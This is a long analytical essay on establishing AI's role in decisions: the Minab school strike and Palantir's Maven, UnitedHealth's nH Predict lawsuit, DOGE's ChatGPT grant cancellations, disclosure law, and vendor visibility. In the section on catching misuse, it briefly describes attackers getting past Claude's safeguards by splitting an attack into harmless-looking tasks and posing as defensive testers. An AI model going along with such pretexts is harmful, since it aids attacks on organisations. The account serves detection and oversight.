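This is a reasonable account of how the target probably got onto a list. However, much of it describes the usual procedure, and people who know that procedure do not necessarily know what happened to this building in February. It also treats old data and AI as rival explanations when both could be true. A program that draws on a database will pass on the database's mistakes and may make them look more credible.

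Past targeting errors don't show whether AI contributed to this one. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied bad targeting data and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) opens with two more recent cases from Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Errors like these happened before the military used AI at anything near today's scale, so an outdated label is about as likely with AI as without it.

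### Two systems that coverage treated as one

Much of the early argument was about the wrong program. The Maven Smart System is targeting software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which helped pick targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also suggest targets, rank them, and propose which unit should strike and with what weapon.

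Albergotti described Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as one of several sources feeding Maven, where it quickly scans and summarizes documents. According to the Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but it does not directly create targets.

Claude was the more famous of the two because it had been in the news over its reported use in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and over Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. Futurism moved directly from discussing the outdated information behind the strike to discussing the military's continued reliance on Claude. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* presented Claude as the chatbot that "speaks" for the targeting computer.

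Press reports blurred the roles of Maven and Claude, attaching a figure of about 1,000 targets to three different claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Dataconomy credited Maven with helping to process 1,000 targets in that time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Only the last claim would make Claude a source of targets.

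heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in selecting targets, contrary to widespread early reports. That seems right on the evidence so far, but a reader who thought of "the AI" as a single system could easily conclude that Maven had not played one either.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. This widely quoted figure is not much help in understanding the Minab strike, because it measures how well software recognizes things in images, and the reported problem at Minab was a wrong label on a building whose location was already known.

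### June: Anthropic's chief executive does not know

In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web pointed out that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether its users followed a rule.

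Amodei's admission that he did not know is credible because a vendor often cannot see inside a classified deployment, and because it was awkward to admit. His belief about the human decision adds almost no evidence, since he had no more access to the facts than his listeners.

The same problem affects a claim that favours the company. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. The source could well know what Anthropic had agreed to supply, but would have trouble knowing what an officer typed into the system on the first day of the war. The claim is more persuasive because the officials who spoke to the Times, who had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, described Claude's role in much the same way.

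### The analyst's note from 2019

The Los Angeles Times, as summarized by The Decoder, gave the most specific explanation for the bad data. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry.

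That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The DIA, which runs both systems, did not directly address the flaws and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

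The Decoder also cited New York Times reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. Images from about 2019 would have been recent enough to show the fence between the school and the base, so their age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at them closely or nobody thought the fence mattered.

American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command vetted this site.

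The note is strong evidence that the government had the right information and failed to pass it on. It explains equally well why a person or a program relying on the database would have been wrong.

### September: Maven recommended the site

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg then cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

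This is the best public evidence of Maven's part in the strike. The sources had been involved in the review, unlike the former officials who in March had reasoned from normal practice. They may have had a motive to blame software, since doing so can shift responsibility away from commanders, but they also criticized the staff. The main weaknesses are that the account comes from anonymous sources through one news organization and that outsiders cannot compare it with the investigators' report.

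If they are right, investigators could connect an AI system to a specific target. The military told Airwars that it could not do this for the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, but some later coverage was less careful. A French article about Bloomberg's findings, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, named Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike in its headline, while its summary listed excessive use of Maven as one contributing factor alongside faulty intelligence and outdated images.

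The four claims come out very differently for the two systems:

| Claim | Maven Smart System | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Very strong: the Pentagon has demonstrated the system in public | Strong: several outlets and Anthropic's chief executive treat its military use as fact |
| Use on the school site | Fairly strong: people in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven recommended it | Weak: Claude worked with Maven in the campaign, but no public evidence connects it to this site |
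| Influence on the strike | Moderate: the same people said that staff trusted Maven too much, but the wrong label might have led to a strike anyway | Very weak: officials and a source close to Anthropic said Claude does not create targets or target lists |
| Human review | A person probably approved the strike, but evidence of a careful check is weak | Unknown: no public account describes anyone checking Claude's output on this site |

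General evidence about Maven's use also supports Bloomberg's account. Hudson wrote in an opinion piece that Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If that is even roughly right, it would be surprising if Maven had played no part in a first-day strike on a fixed target.

Maven's influence is harder to establish. The school was labeled as a military site and stood beside a base that American forces intended to hit. Planners using the same database without Maven could have chosen it too, as planners chose the embassy in 1999. But Maven might have moved the site up to the first day, when checks were under the most pressure, or made officers less inclined to question the target. Outsiders could test the first possibility by comparing Maven's recommendations with the target list from before the software ran. If the school was already on the list for day one, Maven probably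 had little influence on its selection. Testing the second would require evidence of how officers treated similar sites that Maven had not recommended.

### Why human approval leaves the question open

On October 23, retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, because American doctrine has commanders decide whether to strike, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. But an officer's approval, like the doctor's signature on Calder's letter, is weak evidence of a careful review. At a congressional hearing on September 16, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

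Human review requires authority, time and information. Nobody has suggested that the officers at Central Command lacked the authority to reject a target.

It is less clear whether Maven reduced the time officers spent checking what was at each site, because no public source gives that figure. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many teams work at once and staff prepare fixed targets long in advance. Some of the hours saved may also have been clerical time spent moving data between programs, not time spent checking targets. In a video that Palantir posted, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the work had previously involved eight or nine systems, according to ABC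 17 News.

The evidence about the information officers had is worse for the military. Bloomberg's account suggests that Maven's recommendation to strike relied on the target database, which wrongly labelled the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If so, an officer who saw both the label and the recommendation could have mistaken one error for two independent reasons to strike. The analyst's note was in a tool that did not feed the database, and the specialists responsible for looking for civilians had not assessed the site. An officer could therefore have spent a long time on this target and still approved it.

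This is also why more automation could help or hurt. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check would have been valuable at Minab because it would have used information from outside the military's own records.

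Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, has warned of the opposite effect, telling a workshop at Stanford University that integrating Claude into Maven could dilute human judgement. He said that a military with a thousand targets still has to ask whether they are the right ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, said that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

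In the same Task & Purpose article, David Deptula, another retired general, distinguished between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. By that standard, Maven supported the Minab strike. But AI also counts as support whether an officer examines a target more closely after it makes a recommendation or stops checking. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know which images the reviewers opened, how long they spent on them, and how often they rejected Maven's recommendations that day.

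### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's investigators are the people most likely to have those records. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The military later handed the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, the general submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April, and Central Command then held on to it.

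Members of Congress tried several ways to get the Pentagon's report released. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, 25 senators asked for an unclassified version and for information about how the military had identified and targeted the school (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow gave Hegseth until the 26th to provide a release date.

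Around the same time, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon did not confirm this. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report.

The basic facts are clear despite the delay. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The UN mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on what Maven recommended, because the military has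 a duty to check its targets whatever software it uses.

For the same reason, the Pentagon could accept responsibility for the strike in a published report, truthfully blame an outdated database entry, and say very little about AI. That makes the senators' request for details of how the military identified and targeted the school more useful for establishing Maven's role than a general demand for the findings.

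## Courts, legislatures and disclosure laws

Neither reporters nor individual senators could make the Pentagon release its report on Minab. Courts, congressional committees and inspectors general can order people to hand over documents, and some laws require organizations to disclose their use of AI before anyone sues. These orders and laws have produced very detailed evidence about companies and civilian agencies, but they are much less effective at uncovering military secrets.

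### How a lawsuit produces evidence

Suppose the patient sues Calder in a US federal court. Her complaint must state facts that make her claim plausible, or the judge will dismiss it before she sees any of Calder's documents. Saying only that a program refused her operation would probably not be enough. She would have a better chance if she could add that her surgeon's other patients had received the same one-sentence explanation, or that a former reviewer had described the program to a reporter.

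If the complaint survives, discovery begins. She can demand any evidence that is relevant to her claim and proportionate to what is at stake. If Calder objects, a judge decides. Calder will probably ask for a protective order, which would let her lawyers and experts read sensitive documents but not publish them, and might bar them from showing her some of the documents.

A lawsuit can establish what happened without the public learning of it. Documents tend to become public when a party attaches them to a motion or uses them at trial, and many cases end before that. Cen and colleagues found that when courts compelled disclosure about an AI system, clear flaws often led to a settlement.

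The patient's main difficulty is that she needs evidence to obtain evidence, both when she files the complaint and each time Calder objects that a request is irrelevant.

A party that cannot show a program is flawed without seeing its code can use evidence from another case to help win access. TrueAllele is a program that interprets DNA samples for criminal trials. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings with disputes over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett* (2021), the defence could point to FST, a program that used the same general method. Another court had earlier ordered the release of FST's code, and an audit had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

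Companies also argue that a person made the decision, which can help them avoid class actions. When two Black homeowners sued State Farm over its handling of insurance claims, the company admitted using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but said that employees decided each claim individually. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, people whose cases depend on the separate judgements of many employees cannot easily sue as a group. Few people can afford to hire AI experts for a lawsuit over one insurance claim. A company therefore has a reason to stress human review whether or not the review was careful.

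Courts can punish a party that destroys records after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they generally tolerate routine deletion before then. If Calder deletes its logs every 90 days, the patient should warn it in writing of a possible lawsuit well before she is ready to file one.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-documented case about an insurer concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The contractor naviHealth began using it in July 2019 for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance mainly to older Americans. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

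The health news site STAT began reporting on the tool in March 2023. It later found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions, as Cofone recounts. Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued in November 2023, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

The lawsuit is best known for the allegation that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is based on appeals. According to the complaint, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about denials that were never appealed. It also doesn't show whether the tool was responsible for the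 wrong denials, because a doctor working without any program can wrongly deny care too.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The breach of contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. That promise made whether they had done so a legal question. Without it, the plaintiffs might have had no case left and no right to any documents.

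A year later, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) concedes that about 2,000 care coordinators have access to nH Predict and use it to help plan a patient's discharge. The coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only the roughly 122 physicians employed as medical directors can deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on the tool.

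The same document describes a less direct way for the tool to influence denials. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. At that review, they either extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director. If a low estimate brings the review forward by a week, a doctor who never sees the estimate may still end a stay that would otherwise have continued. UnitedHealth says the coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement. Comparing the review dates with the tool's estimates could show how often coordinators departed from them.

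On March 9, 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered the company to produce much of what the plaintiffs wanted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers seven categories:

| What the court ordered | Claim it could help settle |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing-facility reviews since 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Human review: what the company told doctors and coordinators to do |
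| How the tool works, how staff use it, what it was for and who developed it | Use and influence: whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement |
| Documents on buying naviHealth to handle care after hospital, and the savings expected | Influence, but weakly: expected savings show a motive |
| Documents on government investigations of AI in these decisions | Use and influence: what the company told officials |
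| Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Influence and human review: whether staff paid a price for departing from a prediction |
| The internal AI Review Board's records on the tool, and its members' names | Influence: what the company's own reviewers found |
| Names and phone numbers of staff involved in notices ending coverage | Human review: witnesses who can describe how they worked |

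The personnel records may be the most valuable item. If STAT was right about the 1% target, evaluations should show whether coordinators who missed it were penalized. A reviewer who risks a bad evaluation for disagreeing with a program has less authority in practice to overrule it.

Elkins refused to order disclosure of the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. This is a small loss for the plaintiffs' purposes, because code shows how a program computes a prediction but not what staff did with the prediction.

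Elkins also refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals because, according to the company, naviHealth does not use nH Predict there. This refusal may hurt the plaintiffs more. The order goes back to 2017, so they can compare practices before and after the tool arrived. But naviHealth arrived at the same time, and a stricter contractor could have increased denials without any tool. The plaintiffs could separate the two effects by looking at the excluded hospitals, where naviHealth also manages stays. If denials rose just as fast there, the tool was probably not the main cause.

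A Senate subcommittee helped the plaintiffs get around the Catch-22, because it did not have to prove anything before asking for records. In October 2024 it reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Elkins cited this report when she rejected the company's attempt to exclude documents from before July 2019.

The Senate figures cover requests for approval in advance, whereas the named plaintiffs' cases involve stays that had already begun. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance requests in May 2023. Comparing denial rates for those requests before and after that month would therefore be another way to test whether the tool influenced decisions, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

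The process has been slow. The judge moved the deadline for producing the documents from March 30 to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In May, Elkins set March 2027 as the end of fact discovery and December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), so the trial may come later still. Even on the May timetable, a jury would not hear the evidence until more than four years after the patients sued, and a settlement could keep much of it private.

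### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A lawsuit against a US government agency produced a clearer answer in about a year. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and culture, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued in May. They argued mainly that the cancellations violated free speech and that DOGE officials had no legal authority over the grants, neither of which required them to show that anyone had used AI.

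When a court reviews an agency's decision, the agency must normally hand over everything its decision-makers considered. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) recounts that the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. She ruled that the set was incomplete and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT, so the lack of any mention of AI in the first set was not proof that none had been used. She also found that the court had received false assurances that the first set was complete.

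The new evidence showed that NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes.

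Fox's testimony and the spreadsheet of answers leave no serious doubt about access to ChatGPT and its use. The public can check some of this evidence, because the American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS AHA MLA Lawsuit Discovery Materials* lists the exhibits, including ChatGPT's output.

ChatGPT's influence on the cancellations is harder to judge. McMahon found that DOGE used ChatGPT's explanations, along with keyword searches and other criteria, to select grants. But DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, so it cancelled roughly 97% of them. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's request to keep any grant whose listed explanation showed no DEI component. Many of these grants might therefore have been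 cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered. Comparing the grants that got a yes with those that got a no would show how much the answer mattered.

The evidence on human review is much clearer. The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff wrote and sent them, and McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature. Nobody had told him about ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him some of its explanations, he disagreed with them. Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions, not McDonald, and they had read only the short descriptions, not the grant applications.

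The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT and not from the government itself, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". UnitedHealth, by contrast, plays down its tool's role because its contracts promised decisions by clinicians. Both defendants described AI's role in the way that helped them legally, which is a reason to give such accounts little weight without supporting records.

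McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. After videos of the testimony spread online, the government told the court that Fox, one of the witnesses, had received death threats and asked for the videos to be removed, according to NextShark's *DOGE’s ChatGPT-driven grant cuts put Asian American history at risk*.

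### Duties to disclose without a lawsuit

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, under a 2020 executive order that Congress later backed with a statute. For 2024 they listed more than 1,700 uses. An entry usually gives a system's purpose and stage of development. An entry is good evidence that the agency has access to the system and some evidence that the agency uses it, but it cannot show whether the system was used in a particular person's case.

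Inventories also can only include the AI uses that agencies know about. McDonald did not know that DOGE was using ChatGPT on his agency's grants, so a list compiled from his staff's answers would have missed it.

The largest gap in the inventory rules is the deliberate exclusion of national security systems, which US law defines to include systems used for intelligence, for command of military forces or as part of a weapon. The rules also do not require the Defense Department to list its individual uses, so Maven's absence from a public inventory is no evidence about what the military does with it. The national security exclusion does not cover routine administrative software such as payroll, and a script for reviewing hospital contracts would be hard to describe as a national security system.

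The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to private companies, so the patient could not use it to request records from Calder. Agencies can withhold some material, such as classified records, confidential business information and some internal deliberations. Agencies are supposed to answer requests within 20 working days but often take months or years. A requester who sues can make the agency justify what it withheld, and the judge may read the documents in private.

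Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine in the 1970s. If an agency gives this reply whether or not it has the records, the reply is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). An agency can use this response to hide even whether it has access to an AI system.

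Public statements by officials can weaken that defence. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because officials had already acknowledged the agency's interest in them. Schuyler Moore's statement about the 2024 strikes and Admiral Cooper's about Iran would make it difficult for Central Command to refuse to say whether it has records about AI in targeting. It could still classify the records themselves.

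The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more direct right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

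The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

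If Calder were in the EU and refused the operation automatically, the patient could ask which facts about her had counted and what would have changed the answer, without first proving that the program was faulty. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means, so Calder could reply that a doctor had decided. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), limits this defence because it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The patient would then be back to arguing about how much the program influenced the decision and whether a person had properly reviewed it. The GDPR also does not apply to national security, so it does not protect someone whom a military system has marked as a target.

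### Committees and inspectors general

Outsiders who cannot see classified evidence have to rely on officials who can. In the United States these are mainly congressional committees and inspectors general.

A committee can call witnesses, hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. By law, the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee military operations. Any committee with jurisdiction could ask for Maven's recommendations for a given day, the time officers spent on each one and the number they rejected. But a subpoena normally needs the support of the chair or a majority of the committee. Letters from individual members, including most of those about Minab, cannot legally compel a response.

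Committees are less free to publish what they learn, and they usually negotiate with the executive branch over what to declassify. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved a report of about 6,700 pages on the CIA's torture of prisoners in December 2012, and the public received a summary of about 500 pages two years later. Senate rules let the committee vote to release classified information itself, but if the president objects, the full Senate decides. Members also have constitutional immunity for what they say in the chamber. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971.

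An agency that delays often faces few immediate consequences. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but that can be slow. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after a change of president. Withholding money can work faster, but Congress needs the votes to pass a spending law.

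Inspectors general work inside agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can read nearly all of their agency's records and subpoena documents from contractors. The Defense Department's inspector general could in principle compare Central Command's records of a strike with Palantir's. But the office's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven examined how staff had managed the contracts. Inspectors general publish their unclassified reports and send classified ones to the relevant congressional committees, so the public may learn only that a classified report exists.

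Inspectors general have limited independence, and they can recommend changes but cannot order them. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security, although Congress must then receive an explanation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

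### Trade secrets and state secrets

American courts treat commercial and military secrets very differently. A company has no absolute right to withhold a trade secret from a lawsuit. The judge can inspect it privately, let only the other side's lawyers and experts see it, or order a substitute, such as test results instead of code. If Calder claimed its logs were trade secrets, it might keep them from the public, but it would probably have to show at least some of them to the patient's lawyers.

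The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must make the claim personally, and the judge must decide whether the danger is real. But judges do not always have to read the document first, and in *Reynolds* the justices upheld the claim without reading the report.

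The judge can dismiss the case if the plaintiffs cannot prove it without the secret evidence, or if the defendant would need that evidence to defend itself. Otherwise the case continues. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a lawsuit against Jeppesen, a company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries that tortured them. It held that the company could not defend itself without risking state secrets, even though much about the flights was already public. A private vendor of targeting software could receive the same protection if the government intervened in the case.

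A lawsuit by victims' families over a strike such as the one in Minab would probably fail before a judge considered whether Maven's records were secret. US law generally bars damages claims against the government for combat operations and for injuries suffered abroad.

Criminal trials are different because the government can lose its case by keeping evidence secret. Suppose a classified AI system first identified the defendant as a suspect. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge can review the secret evidence privately and approve an unclassified summary if the defendant could defend himself as well with it as with the original. If no summary is adequate and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges. But prosecutors may build the case on other evidence and never mention the system, and defense lawyers could then ask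 about it only if they already suspected it existed.

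## What AI vendors and cloud providers can see

Calder may have deleted its logs by the time a judge orders it to hand them over. A vendor that ran the program on its own servers may still have a record of the patient's request, and US courts can subpoena companies that are not parties to a lawsuit. The vendor has less at stake than Calder in one patient's case, although it has a reason not to embarrass a customer. How much a vendor can see depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

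### Five ways to supply a model

| Arrangement | Who the user is | How much they use | What they ask and receive | Can the supplier stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own hosted service | Account, payment details and internet address, any of which may be false | Exact counts | Visible for as long as the supplier keeps logs | Yes, almost at once |
| Hosted service without data retention | The same | Exact counts, from billing | Visible to automatic checks while a request runs, then gone | Yes, almost at once |
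| Resale through another company's cloud | The cloud company knows the customer; the model's developer may not | The cloud company has exact counts; the developer may get only totals | Depends on the contracts; the developer often sees nothing | The cloud company can; the developer usually has to go through it |
| Customer's air-gapped network | The organization that signed the contract, but not its individual users | Nothing after delivery, unless the customer reports it | Nothing | Only by withholding updates and new versions |
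| Openly released weights | At most, who downloaded a copy from the official page | Nothing | Nothing | No |

If Calder used a vendor's ordinary hosted service, the vendor's log for 10:42 would contain the patient's file and the program's answer. That would be nearly the best possible evidence of use, but vendors often delete such logs after a month or so.

Some customers, particularly in health care and finance, negotiate a service that keeps no content from a request after answering it. The vendor could then confirm that Calder had sent 4,000 requests that day, but not that one of them concerned the patient. A court could not recover the content either. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement.

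When a cloud provider resells a developer's AI model, each company holds only part of the evidence about how the customer uses it, so an outsider who asks only the developer may get an honest but useless answer. The evidence was split this way when the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

A developer that delivers a model to an air-gapped network knows who its customer is, and that customer will probably come back for the next version. A developer that publishes its weights may never learn who runs them. Its licence can forbid some uses, but it cannot detect violations. Organizations with something to hide can choose either arrangement if they expect scrutiny, so suppliers tend to know less about them than about other customers.

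### Catching misuse on a vendor's own service

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such safeguards generally rely on *classifiers*, programs that label each request or answer by type. A single label is weak evidence of misuse, because a security researcher and a criminal may ask the same question. Staff therefore look for patterns across an account, and for other accounts that share its payment details or internet address.

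In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model, Claude, that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic traced the operation over ten days and banned the accounts. Because it had the content of the attackers' exchanges with Claude, it could estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, which the victims would have struggled to work out from the attacks alone.

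In September 2026 Anthropic reported detecting an Iran-linked user on its own service. The company could therefore learn more about that user than about the American forces using Claude in their campaign against Iran.

This kind of detection has two weaknesses as evidence for outsiders. A vendor reports only the users it catches and chooses to write about, so nobody can calculate how many it misses. Outsiders also must trust the vendor's identification of the user. After the 2025 report, some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its conclusion about China.

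### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its services twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In the first review, which Microsoft (2025) described in May, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

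Microsoft also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices, or what happened on the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. These gaps made the finding weak evidence that there was no harmful use. If such a review would uncover harmful use one time in five when it existed (an invented figure), finding none would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, reducing the odds of harmful use by only a fifth.

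On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts the main findings. Intelligence sources said the unit turned to Microsoft because its own equipment could not hold an entire population's calls. By July, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

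At the standard rate for digital telephone audio, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of calls. It would also hold a year of continuous, ordinary high-definition video from nearly 600 cameras. Someone who saw only the total could not tell whether it was audio or video. The storage figure the AP published six months earlier for the same military had the same limitation.

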